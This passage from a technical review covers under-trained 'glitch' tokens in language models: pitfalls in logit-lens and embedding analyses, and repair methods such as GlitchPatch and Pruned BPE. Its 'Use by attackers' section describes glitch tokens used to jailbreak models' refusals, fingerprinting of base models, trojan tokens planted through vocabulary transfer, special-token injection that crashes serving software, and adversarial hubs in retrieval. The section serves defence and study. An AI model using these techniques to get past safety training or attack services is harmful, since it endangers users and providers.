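The hubness explanation also has trouble with GPT2-xl. This model's most central tokens are common ones, such as " It", " That" and " There", so these should be its Euclidean hubs. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-J, the strange tokens should be about 3.8 from an ordinary token, while two ordinary tokens are only 2.6 apart. Yet Rumbelow and Watkins apply their description of the neighbour lists to all three models. The discrepancy may arise because they used cosine distance, which depends on the vectors' positions relative to zero as well as to the centroid.

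### Why a list of top tokens can be junk

Researchers often interpret a vector by multiplying it by the output embeddings and listing the tokens with the highest logits. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in a 2020 post to see what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer.

Researchers also apply it to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to one concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the formula for the logits of feature *i* as

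ℓ(*f<sub>i</sub>*) = *W*<sub>unembed</sub><sup>⊤</sup> LN(*d<sub>i</sub>*)

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's vector and LN is the model's final layer normalization. It treats the highest-scoring tokens as a faithful explanation of the feature's role.

Training leaves the output embeddings of unused tokens pointing in similar directions, away from the average hidden state, and this can make such a list misleading. Write the output embedding of an unused token as *u<sub>i</sub>* = *g* + *r<sub>i</sub>*, where *g* is the part they share. Its logit for a vector *v* is then

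*u<sub>i</sub>* · *v* = *g* · *v* + *r<sub>i</sub>* · *v*

If *g* · *v* is large, all the unused tokens get high logits together, whatever *v* represents.

The next table gives an invented example, which leaves out layer normalization for simplicity. The feature *v* = (−0.4, 0.9) mainly promotes words about politics, and the hidden state *h* = (5, 0) is typical of the model.

| Token | Output embedding | Logit from *v* alone | Logit from *h* | Logit from *h* + *v* |
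|---|---|---|---|---|
| " policy" | (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| " law" | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| " banana" | (0.5, −0.8) | −0.92 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| "useRalative" | (−3, 0.1) | 1.29 | −15 | −13.71 |
| "$PostalCodesNL" | (−3, −0.1) | 1.11 | −15 | −13.89 |

Based on *v* alone, the top two tokens are junk, and someone might conclude that the feature is about programming. In the running model, the feature actually makes " law" more probable than " banana". It also raises the junk logits by more than 1, but the rest of the hidden state keeps them so low that this makes no practical difference. Applying the logit lens to the feature alone leaves out the rest of the hidden state.

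A vector has this problem only if its component along *g* is large enough. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. Among 50,000 ordinary tokens with equally long vectors, the tenth-highest similarity to a random *v* would be about 0.13. Unused tokens with vectors of the same length therefore fill the top ten only if *v*'s similarity to their shared direction exceeds roughly 0.13. If their vectors are twice as long, about 0.06 is enough.

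This argument is derived from the formula, and there seems to be no published count of how many sparse-autoencoder features have the effect it describes. Several published results show related distortions.

### Published cases

The closest case is in GPT2-small, where each of the 144 attention heads reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the model's 768-dimensional space. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) wanted to label each head with the tokens most strongly connected to it. They projected each token's output embedding onto a head's subspace and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection.

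A random 64-dimensional subspace preserves about √(64/768) = 29% of a vector's length. A token with a norm of 6 would therefore score about 1.7 for almost any head, and one with a norm of 3 only about 0.9. Long vectors can end up on every head's list for this reason alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that rescaling all the vectors to the same length made less interpretable tokens score lower. The vectors also leaned towards their mean, with an average cosine similarity of 0.518 to it. They therefore subtracted the mean *ē* before rescaling and used the score

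‖*P*(*e<sub>t</sub>* − *ē*)‖ / ‖*e<sub>t</sub>* − *ē*‖

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is the token's output embedding and *P* projects it onto the head's subspace.

Very short vectors cause a different problem. *Backward Lens* (2024) applied the logit lens to gradients in GPT-2 models and found that near-zero vectors give nearly the same tokens as a zero vector. GPT-2 still ranks every token for a zero vector, by a constant specific to each token that is the same in every prompt. Rescaling the gradients before applying the lens removed some unclear tokens, such as "VIDIA", and revealed more tokens related to the correct answer, "Paris".

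Common tokens can also crowd out informative ones. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applied the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts. For one text, Mistral's top six tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". With the paper's filter, EmbFilter, the top six included "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent tokens dominate the predictions read from early layers, and interpreted these predictions as statistical guesses that later layers replace. It used the tuned lens, which learns a linear map and a constant vector for each layer, because applying the output embeddings directly to middle layers can be unreliable. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so if an early layer contains little information about the next token, the best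 match is close to the average prediction, in which frequent tokens rank highest. The lens could therefore produce the frequent tokens through its constant vector, even if the layer doesn't encode a guess.

### Reading training data from the output matrix

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) interpreted the output matrix without using hidden states. The paper used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the leading 30 directions and treated them as evidence of what the model had learned.

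For Gemma-2-2B, the leading direction and the most coherent directions consisted of English tokens spelled with the archaic long s, such as "itſelf" and "Monſieur". Miyashita concluded that old printed books made up a substantial part of Gemma's training data and had a dominant influence on the matrix.

Under-trained tokens could produce the same result. The coherence score, 0.88 for the long-s group, is the average cosine similarity among the 20 tokens. Tokens that share a direction because they are unused would also score highly, and Miyashita suggests elsewhere in the paper that unused tokens all point in the same "garbage" direction. The presence of these strings in the vocabulary shows only that the text used to build the tokenizer included old books.

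The case for this explanation is stronger for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its most coherent groups, scoring up to 0.66, contained Korean characters with no shared meaning. Miyashita attributed them to a large volume of Korean text that the model had not connected to meaning. But Land and Bartolo found rare Korean syllables among the under-trained tokens in the earlier Qwen1.5, and one would expect such tokens to share a direction without sharing a meaning. Testing whether the models can repeat the Korean and long-s tokens would help decide between the two explanations.

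The method has two further weaknesses. Miyashita did not subtract the mean, so the leading direction may largely reflect a shift that all the embeddings share. For example, the vectors (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1) have singular values of 6.16 and 1.41, but subtracting their mean, (3, 0), makes both values 1.41. Gemma's first two singular values, 409.66 and 107.16, differ by a similar factor. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, because reversing both its left and right singular vectors leaves the matrix unchanged. Listing only the tokens with the highest scores shows one end of each direction, and the software's choice of sign determines which end.

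### Points between tokens

Researchers can also ask a model to interpret a vector. *Mapping the semantic void* had GPT-J define artificial input vectors. Many of the definitions were about group membership. Definitions involving small, round or sharp things were also common at distances of about 2 to 200 from the centroid, and beyond 500 most definitions described people who share a characteristic. The post tentatively interprets this pattern as a primitive ontology, a basic scheme of concepts in the model.

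Ordinary words lost their meaning in the same way. As the vector for " hatred" moved further in one direction, GPT-J first gave normal definitions, then circular ones, and eventually defined the word as "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

A simple control weakens the ontology interpretation. The author later prompted GPT-J to define an empty string, with no artificial vector in the prompt, and it produced "A person who is a member of a group." The follow-up, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, compares such answers across several models and finds many of the same odd themes. These definitions are therefore probably what a model writes when the prompt gives it nothing to define, and they provide little information about the vector's location.

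Some readers suspected that layer normalization caused the changes with distance. GPT-J's layers rescale a vector before using it, so only its direction affects their output. At a distance of 0.5 from the centroid, an artificial vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the centroid. At a distance of 10, the similarity is 0.17 and the direction is almost entirely random, so rescaling can't explain why the definitions kept changing at greater distances. A possible reason is that the model adds each layer's output to the original, unscaled vector, and an extremely long vector would make those outputs negligible by comparison.

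*Mapping the semantic void II* continues the experiment with points between pairs of tokens. Labelling these points by their nearest token would be unreliable in GPT-J. The midpoint of two unrelated tokens is 0.71 from each of them and about 0.71 from the glitch tokens at the centroid. About 1,000 GPT-J tokens are unusually close to the centroid, so any of them could be the label.

### Checking a result

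The easiest check is to remove under-trained tokens from the vocabulary and recompute the list. Land and Bartolo's indicators can identify candidates for removal. If the top tokens change from junk to a coherent set of words, the original list probably reflected the shared direction. Publishing both lists is best, because some features may really be about spam or software logs.

Subtracting the mean changes cosine similarities, and in GPT-J it removes the main advantage of the tokens at the centroid. It doesn't change Euclidean distances. Subtracting the mean from the output embeddings also doesn't change a logit-lens ranking, because every logit shifts by the same amount. To change the ranking, one has to either rescale the output embeddings as well, as Yamagiwa and colleagues did, or remove the component of *v* along the unused tokens' shared direction. In the invented example, removing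 that component turns *v* into (0, 0.9). The logits of " policy" and " law" are then 0.9 and 0.81, and those of the junk tokens are 0.09 and −0.09.

Subtracting the mean from hidden states can make junk tokens rank first. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) recommends this subtraction for steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. The method averages the hidden states for text with some desired property and subtracts the average for general text. Subtracting the general average improves steering, but that average also keeps the logits of unused tokens low. In the example, *h* + *v* gives the junk tokens logits of about −14, but subtracting *h* leaves *v*, which ranks them first.

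A set of tokens may be unusually close together because of how common they are in the training data, so a researcher should compare it with random sets of equally common tokens. When the training data isn't public, indicators from the model's weights can replace the token counts, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment on incomplete characters.

For nearest-neighbour searches, there are methods that correct for hubs directly. Nielsen and colleagues list eleven and recommend using one whenever researchers compare hidden states or vocabulary vectors with each other. One of them, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine similarity of *x* and *y* with

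2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

where *r* is a point's average similarity to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose a word has a similarity of 0.75 with a hub and 0.70 with a true synonym, and that *r* is 0.8 for the hub and 0.6 for the synonym. Leaving out the word's own *r*, which affects both equally, the hub scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and the synonym 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Reducing the number of dimensions is less dependable. Radovanović and colleagues found that it may not be an easy fix, because hubness depends on how many dimensions the data effectively use.

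The most direct way to test a feature is to add its vector to the hidden states while the model processes ordinary text, and measure whether the listed tokens become more probable than they do with a random vector of the same length. The measurement should use probabilities, not logits. In the example, adding *v* raises the logit of "useRalative" by 1.29, more than it raises the logit of any real word, but the token's probability remains well below one in a million.

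## Use by attackers

Many products put text written by strangers, including product names, database fields, code and web pages, into a model's prompt. Anyone who controls such text can put a glitch token in it. They can often find candidates using an open model with the same vocabulary, without access to the target model. Tang and colleagues warn in the GlitchPatch study that an error on one string can spread to the product's next steps, such as searching a database or running code.

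In tests on realistic tasks, most of the damage was limited to the glitch token itself, so a planted token seems more likely to corrupt a name than the whole answer.

In the safety tests, the attacker is instead a user who adds a glitch token to a harmful request to make the model answer it rather than refuse.

### Unsafe answers before and after repair

In August 2026, Tang and colleagues reported in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens readily bypassed models' safety mechanisms. On average, 96.36% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 2.87% after the researchers edited the tokens' embeddings with their repair method, GlitchEdit. The effect carried over to other model families, other tokenizers, commercial systems and moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. The researchers informed nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The abstract gives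 the two averages but does not name the models or give a rate for the same requests without glitch tokens.

The GlitchPatch study followed in October, and five of its six authors had also worked on the August paper. The study gave each of three open models 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a glitch token drawn at random from all the tokens that model had failed on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without repair and with each of four repair methods.

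| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Mean | 23.4 | 21.2 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 |

### Why the two studies differ

Tang and colleagues write that the October test follows the August one and reproduces its findings, though the effect in October was only about a quarter as large.

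The choice of tokens probably explains much of the gap. In October, GlitchEdit repaired only 53% to 65% of these three models' glitch tokens. If the August test had used a similar random sample, and the unrepaired tokens had stayed 96% unsafe, the unsafe rate after repair would have been at least 34%, not 2.87%. So the August tokens were probably ones that GlitchEdit handles well, unless it can make a token safe without fixing the model's ability to repeat, spell and count it.

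The number of attempts could matter as much. If a random glitch token works 23.4% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tokens works is 1 − 0.766<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches 96% after about 12 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some requests whatever the token, but an attacker who can try many tokens will still do better than the October average.

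The October test also used only three models and cut off every answer at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. A model would pass if its answer started with a warning and became harmful only after the cutoff.

The October figure is therefore the better estimate for an arbitrary glitch token. The August figure may be closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve, but this is only a guess without the details of the attack.

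### How much of the effect comes from the tokens

Some models answer harmful requests even without a glitch token, so the unsafe rates alone don't show how much harm the tokens cause. The October study did not run the same requests without glitch tokens. The closest thing to a control is the GlitchPatch column, because that method keeps the characters the same and only splits them into different tokens, which the model handles well.

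This change alone lowered the mean rate of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%. The true effect of the tokens may be somewhat larger, because GlitchPatch failed to repair between 9% and 19% of the glitch tokens in these models. If those tokens still caused unsafe answers at the original rate, they would account for about 3.3 of the remaining 6.1 percentage points, and the rate for repaired tokens would be about 3%.

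This is not the rate for the plain requests, because the text still contains the odd string. GlitchPatch also picks the replacement the model handles best, so an arbitrary split into ordinary tokens might lower the rate less.

The August result supports the same conclusion, since editing a token's embedding doesn't change the text of the request either. But Tang and colleagues describe GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behaviour directly, so some of the drop to 2.87% could come from making the model refuse more rather than from removing whatever the glitch tokens did.

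### Missing safety training or a garbled request

One explanation is that safety training doesn't cover these inputs. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests, and rare tokens will hardly ever appear in those examples. The model may then fail to recognize a request containing such a token as harmful, even though it can still interpret the other words well enough to answer.

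Alternatively, anything that garbles a request might have the same effect. *Mind the Inconspicuous* found that end-of-sequence tokens, which mark where a text ends, also weaken refusals. These tokens are normally very common in training, so a token doesn't have to be rare to weaken refusals.

Attack strings that transfer between tokenizers are also evidence that garbling, rather than under-training, weakens refusals. A string that is one junk token in one vocabulary is usually several ordinary tokens in another, so a model that uses the second vocabulary doesn't receive the under-trained vector. If the string still weakens that model's refusals, under-training can't be the reason, unless both vocabularies contain the same junk token.

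In the October results, however, most of the unsafe answers disappear when GlitchPatch splits the string into ordinary tokens, much as a different tokenizer would. An odd-looking string is therefore not enough to produce the full effect in these three models, so how they process the glitch token itself must matter.

The cause may not be under-training, because the random sample also included tokens on which the models had failed only at counting. A test to separate these explanations would compare tokens known to be rare in training with tokens on which models fail only at counting, and would include controls with a misspelled word, a random ordinary word and no insertion. So far, the evidence supports an effect of glitch tokens on refusals, but not the claim that missing safety training causes it.

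Defenders can act without knowing what causes the failures. A company can repair the tokens, and it can also check incoming text for strings its model is known to mishandle. The open-source tool garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test with 100 suspected glitch tokens and a longer version. The short test is off by default, so a routine scan will skip it.

### Identifying the model behind a product

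Glitch tokens can also reveal which base model a company has built its product on. The idea dates from the early research on these tokens. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page lists a post on it, *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, by the pseudonymous writers janus and jdp.

The method works because fine-tuning barely changes the input vectors of tokens that are missing from its data, at least in untied models. Fine-tuning does change the layers that process those vectors, so a model that still fails on these tokens may give a different wrong answer.

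The strings a model fails on are mainly evidence of which vocabulary it uses, and many unrelated models share a vocabulary. For example, a product that fails on junk tokens from OpenAI's cl100k could run on an OpenAI model, or on Llama 3 or Qwen, which extended that vocabulary. Wrong answers identical to those of a known model are more specific evidence of which model the product runs on. The best evidence combines glitch tokens with other clues, as with the leaked early version of Mistral's "medium" model.

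Someone might test a product's responses to under-trained tokens to check whether the company is respecting a model's licence. An attacker could use the same test to learn which open model the product relies on, then develop attacks using the public weights without sending the company any suspicious requests. Under-trained tokens can also expose training data, as the gambling phrases in GPT-5's vocabulary did. Repairing the tokens would remove most of the evidence of which model was used, so a product that handles them normally could still be based on the suspected model.

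### A token planted in another model's vocabulary

Model identification relies on under-training, but several related attacks do not. One targets developers who combine models with different vocabularies. These developers often transfer tokens from one model (the donor) to another (the base), which needs a new vector for each token. Common tools approximate each token's donor vector as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for tokens that both models have, then apply the same weights to the base model's vectors for those shared tokens. If a token lies halfway between " cat" and " dog" in the donor, the tool puts it halfway between them in the base.

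Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, showed that an attacker can exploit this step with a single added token. The donor model never outputs the token in normal use, but the base model outputs it constantly after the transfer. The token could insert abusive text into answers or cut them short, depending on the text the attacker assigns to it.

The tests covered all 20 donor-base pairings of five small models from different families. In nearly every pairing, the base model wrote the token often and the donor almost never did. With Ministral-3B as donor and Qwen2-0.5B as base, the base model wrote the token in every answer to a set of maths problems, and the donor wrote it in none. The donors' benchmark scores hardly changed, so benchmarking a donor before using it would not reveal the problem.

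Merging the affected model with a clean version did not help in the two pairs the researchers tested, where the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of answers. A short round of fine-tuning reduced its appearances to almost zero, but they returned when the researchers lengthened the token's vector by 20%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning hides the token without removing it. An attacker usually can't change a vector in somebody else's model, though, so fine-tuning may protect better than this result suggests.

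Land and Bartolo's detector marked most of the planted tokens as safe, and flagged a few only because their vectors were short. This is expected because an attacker chooses a planted token's vector deliberately, while a glitch token's vector is a by-product of training. Liu and colleagues recommend checking new vocabulary rows at the time of transfer and verifying where they came from. Running the combined model on a few ordinary prompts should also expose a token that appears in almost every answer.

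### Special tokens that crash servers

Special tokens mark where a message begins or where an image belongs. If the software that runs a model also accepts these tokens in a user's text, it can treat the user's input as its own instructions and fail. *Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

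Ding and colleagues report in the abstract of their Black Hat talk, *Token Injection* (2025), that one prompt made up only of special tokens can crash an entire service, and that the attacker doesn't need to log in. They confirmed problems in six widely used serving programs, including vLLM and Ollama, and on platforms run by Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others. Because one server often handles hundreds of users, a single request can interrupt service for all of them. They also searched for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations and found none, but they could test only from the outside, so such attacks may still be possible.

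By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA's platform and Microsoft had fixed the problem. The developers of four other programs had not responded, MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta said users could only disrupt their own sessions.

The remedy is to remove special tokens from user input or treat them as plain text. Hugging Face's software has an option for this, but it is off for almost all open models, and the speakers note that serving programs fail to start when it is on. The fault is in the surrounding software, not in what the model learned, so it doesn't matter whether the tokens are under-trained.

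### Planted hubs in search systems

Retrieval systems store a vector for each document, image or recording and return the items closest to a user's query. Hubs occur naturally among these items too, and an attacker can create one on purpose.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made small changes to images and audio clips to move their vectors towards the centre of a set of query vectors. In a test with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions as queries, one image altered using only 100 of the captions came first for more than 21,000 captions. The most common natural hub, an unaltered image, came first for 102.

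Systems that accept uploads from the public, such as online shops, music services and social media, are the most exposed, especially if they use a publicly available model to compute the vectors. The danger is greater when a language model uses the results, because one planted document can then influence its answers to many questions. This attack exploits how distances behave in high-dimensional spaces. It doesn't depend on rare tokens either, and it works on images and sound.

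Zhang and colleagues found that the usual corrections for natural hubs fail against planted hubs that target a single topic. Such a hub is close to only a small share of all queries, so it stands out less. Newer defences look for planted hubs directly. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes an open-source scanner that clearly separated planted items from normal ones in a test on a million web documents. But a new hub can do damage between periodic scans, so *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) recommends checking each document before adding it to the store, and found this fast enough for a working system. The check has to let through glossaries and overviews, which are legitimately close to many queries.

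## Preventing and repairing under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens are easiest to prevent before training, when changing the vocabulary only requires rerunning the tokenizer software. After training, a developer has to repair the bad tokens one by one or keep them out of the model's input.

### Choosing the text and the merges

The first precaution is to build the tokenizer from the model's own training data, as EleutherAI did for GPT-NeoX, which had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. But a sample of that data can still be too small. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) collected 14.4 million code files to train small models and built the tokenizers from a random 36,052 of them. If a string occurs in only one file and that file is sampled, the string is about 400 times as common in the sample as in the full collection. For ordinary BPE, they applied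 Land and Bartolo's test to the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and 640 of those 646 tokens were under-trained. The total may be higher, since they didn't test the rest.

Some of these tokens appeared early. "PHPFHIR", which comes from a single project called FHIR, was among the first 5,000 merges.

The remedy is to limit how much one source can contribute to a merge. Instead of the pair with the highest frequency *F*, the most successful version of Source-Attributed BPE merges the pair with the highest value of

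*F* × log *R* × *L*

where *R* is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and *L* the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 1,000 times in one repository scores zero, because log 1 = 0. A pair that occurs 200 times across 50 repositories and four languages scores 200 × 3.91 × 4, or about 3,130, and is merged first.

The method reduced the number of confirmed under-trained tokens from 640 to 44. It also improved compression slightly, from 3.62 to 3.64 bytes per token on newer code, and the share of the vocabulary that appeared in this code rose from 89% to 96%. The finished tokenizer encodes text like any other BPE tokenizer, so the method adds no overhead later. Most of the remaining under-trained tokens are fragments of common words, such as "trieve" from "retrieve", which the formula doesn't penalize because they occur in many repositories.

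Chizhov and colleagues tested only on code, with 100-million-parameter models. For prose, they suggest treating documents or books as the sources, but they have not tried this. The benefit for large multilingual vocabularies is also uncertain. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% of the most suspicious tokens were non-Latin words or characters, and nobody has traced these to single sources.

Before training, the developer should also look for unreachable tokens by decoding each token and re-encoding the result. Fan and colleagues ran this check on Llama 2 and found 224 unreachable tokens among 32,000. Tokens that hold only part of a character need a separate check.

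### Hiding intermediate fragments

*Pruned BPE* keeps fragments such as " TheNitrome" for building longer tokens but hides them from the model. It trains BPE as usual, counts how often each token appears in the finished encoding, and marks the rare ones as internal. If an internal token remains after merging, the tokenizer splits it into the two pieces it came from, and repeats this until only visible tokens remain. Further merges create new tokens to fill the vacated places in the vocabulary.

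The gain in compression is small. With a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, the method hid 458 fragments and shortened the encoded text by 0.36%. Adding 2,000 tokens to an ordinary vocabulary shortens it by 1.5% to 3.8%. These experiments measured the length of the encoded text, not the accuracy of a model trained on it.

Refilling the vocabulary after removing rare tokens matters. *Pruned BPE* cites earlier work by Cognetta and colleagues, who replaced rare tokens in translation models with their parts but did not refill the vocabulary. This brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance much worse.

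Long junk tokens are easier to remove, since nothing else is built from them. To find a safe order for deleting tokens, Purason and colleagues count a token every time it appears during encoding, including when it is only a step towards a longer token. A token's count is then never lower than that of any token built from it. If the developer deletes from the lowest count upwards, starting with the longer token in a tie, no remaining token loses a piece it needs. *Dynamic-Programming-Guided Hierarchical BPE and Empirical Analysis of Vocabulary Pruning* (2026) also protects these pieces, but ranks tokens by how often they appear when text is split into as few tokens as possible.

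LiteToken, from Sun and colleagues, removes fragments from the tokenizer of an already trained model. It splits each leftover fragment into smaller tokens, then merges the pieces without using any fragments. For example, Qwen's tokenizer encodes " corruptions" as " cor" and "ruptions". LiteToken splits the word into " cor", "ru", "ption" and "s", then merges these into " corruption" and "s". The model needs no further training because the removed tokens rarely appeared in its training data.

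The change made little difference on ordinary questions. Qwen3-8B's score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 0.833 to 0.829. Perplexity differed by up to about 0.5 on sentences chosen because they contain fragments. That is roughly 5% for Qwen3-8B, which matters more than Sun and colleagues suggest.

Adding misspellings that force the tokenizer to use fragments lowered Qwen3-8B's question-answering score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with LiteToken. But LiteToken raised the score on the misspelled questions only from 79.66 to 80.16, so part of the difference between the two drops must come from a slightly lower score on the correctly spelled questions.

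### Random segmentation and byte-level models

Another approach is to keep the fragments and make sure they appear in the model's training data. BPE-dropout randomly skips some merges during model training, so the same word is split in different ways. If " TheNitromeFan" occurs 998 times and the tokenizer skips its final merge 10% of the time, " TheNitrome" appears as a separate token about 100 times, whereas ordinary BPE would hardly ever produce it. According to *Pruned BPE*, BPE-dropout made some translation models more robust.

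Skipping merges splits text into more tokens, so training on the same text takes more computation. The developer also has to retokenize the text on each pass to get different splits. The method can't help with strings missing from the training data, because there is nothing to split.

Unlike byte-level BPE, a byte-level model never merges bytes into longer tokens. The only vocabulary entries that ordinary text never uses are a few control markers and the 13 byte values that never occur in UTF-8.

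Byte-level models have to process much longer sequences. The code tokenizers of Chizhov and colleagues average about 3.6 bytes per token, so a byte-level model would have about 3.6 times as many positions to process for the same code. Standard attention compares every position with every earlier one, so it would make about 13 times as many comparisons. Some designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes into larger units before the main layers.

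Gradient gating and Coupled Adam modify training to limit how far rare tokens' vectors drift, but the model still can't learn a string that never appears in its training data.

### Repairs inside the model

Fine-tuning a trained model on the tokens it gets wrong is the obvious repair, but it can damage the model's other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 repetition exercises, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. Fan and colleagues saw a smaller drop with their own exercises, from 46.4% to 42.3%. Three published methods therefore make narrower changes.

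GlitchProber corrects a model's activations on known glitch tokens. It first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model to find which neurons in the later feed-forward networks are active for more than 99% of the tokens and which are never active. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant to the values of the usually active neurons and divides the values of the never-active neurons by another constant. It calculates both constants from the average difference in activations between glitch and normal tokens.

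In Zhang and colleagues' test, this repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average across five models, compared with 37% for constants chosen without measuring the gap. Llama 2's MMLU score fell to 41.7%. When Fan and colleagues tried GlitchProber, they found almost no loss for Llama 2, but Yi 6B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 40.7% to 11.2%. The side effects evidently vary a lot between models and implementations.

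GlitchEdit changes a glitch token's embedding by mixing it with those of one to ten normal neighbours. It tries different proportions and keeps a change only if the model then behaves better. The edited model runs as fast as before, but if its input and output embeddings are tied, the edit also changes the score the model gives the token when predicting the next one. It is not obvious why mixing in other tokens' vectors should help a model spell a string. Perhaps many glitch tokens fail only narrowly, so a small shift is enough.

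GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component called a gated adapter. In each of the chosen layers, it replaces two weight matrices *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + λ(α/*r*)*AB*

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices that meet in only *r* = 4 dimensions, and α is a scaling constant, also 4. In Llama 2 7B, each *W* has about 45 million entries, while *A* and *B* together have about 60,000. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model runs unchanged on other prompts.

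Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average. They trained the adapter on the glitch tokens and their correct answers and then scored it on the same tokens, so the figure shows that the adapter can learn the answers, but not how well the repair works on other kinds of request.

They also call the method lossless, but Gemma 2B's GSM8K score fell from 11.0% to 9.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 75.6% to 77.3%. If the gate had stayed closed, only evaluation noise should have changed the scores. Gemma's list has nearly 30,000 glitch tokens, so the gate probably opened on some test questions.

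### Why deleting a merge breaks other words

GlitchPatch changes the tokens a model receives without modifying the model. Tang and colleagues first tried the simplest version, deleting the merge that creates each glitch token so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier.

The Qwen3.8-27B tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", which is a glitch token. Removing the merge that forms "rastructure" therefore also stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". The word then reaches the model as three tokens, and the model fails the tests on it.

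In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the last merge of every glitch token repaired about 8,100 of them but broke about 10,300 normal tokens, so the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Going back two or three merges broke even more normal tokens.

GlitchPatch avoids this by running after the tokenizer has finished, as Pruned BPE and LiteToken do. By then, "Infrastructure" is a single token, so GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only where it remains a separate token.

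### How GlitchPatch chooses another spelling

GlitchPatch does most of its work before anyone uses the model. For each glitch token, it looks for other sequences of tokens that spell exactly the same bytes:

1. It treats the positions between the bytes as points and draws a link between two points wherever a normal token covers the bytes in between. Every route from the first point to the last is a possible spelling. For "rastructure", routes could include "rast" + "ructure" and "ra" + "structure", if those pieces are normal tokens.
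2. It ranks the routes by a quick estimate based on how often the model fails on each piece and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, with a small penalty for length. Only the best eight go further.
3. It discards any spelling that fails one of three check prompts, one each for repeating, spelling and counting.
4. It tries the remaining spellings on 12 more prompts and calculates a utility for each.
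5. It tests the spelling with the highest utility on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up.

The utility of a spelling *p* for a glitch token *g* is

*U*(*g*, *p*) = *N*<sub>fix</sub>/*m* − κ*N*<sub>reg</sub>/*m*<sub>+</sub> − λΔ/*B*

Here *m* is the number of prompts (12), and *m*<sub>+</sub> is the number the model passed with the original token. *N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of failures that become passes with the new spelling, *N*<sub>reg</sub> is the number of passes that become failures, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. By default, κ = 2, λ = 0.02 and *B* = 8, and the utility must exceed 0.05.

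Suppose the model passes 8 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A two-token spelling that fixes three failures but causes a new one scores 3/12 − 2 × 1/8 − 0.02 × 1/8 = −0.0025, so GlitchPatch rejects it. A three-token spelling that fixes two failures and causes none scores 2/12 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.16, which is high enough.

If the model fails all 12 prompts with the original token, *m*<sub>+</sub> is zero, so the utility is undefined and GlitchPatch leaves the token unchanged. It therefore skips the worst tokens, although these are only about 0.1% of the total in Qwen3.8-27B.

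The result is a table that lists each repairable glitch token with its replacement. After the tokenizer encodes a prompt, the software looks up each token in the table and substitutes any replacement before the model receives the input. This can help the model both interpret the string and repeat it, because the model receives familiar pieces and can output those same pieces instead of the glitch token, which has a very low logit. If the string isn't in the prompt, the method has nothing to replace.

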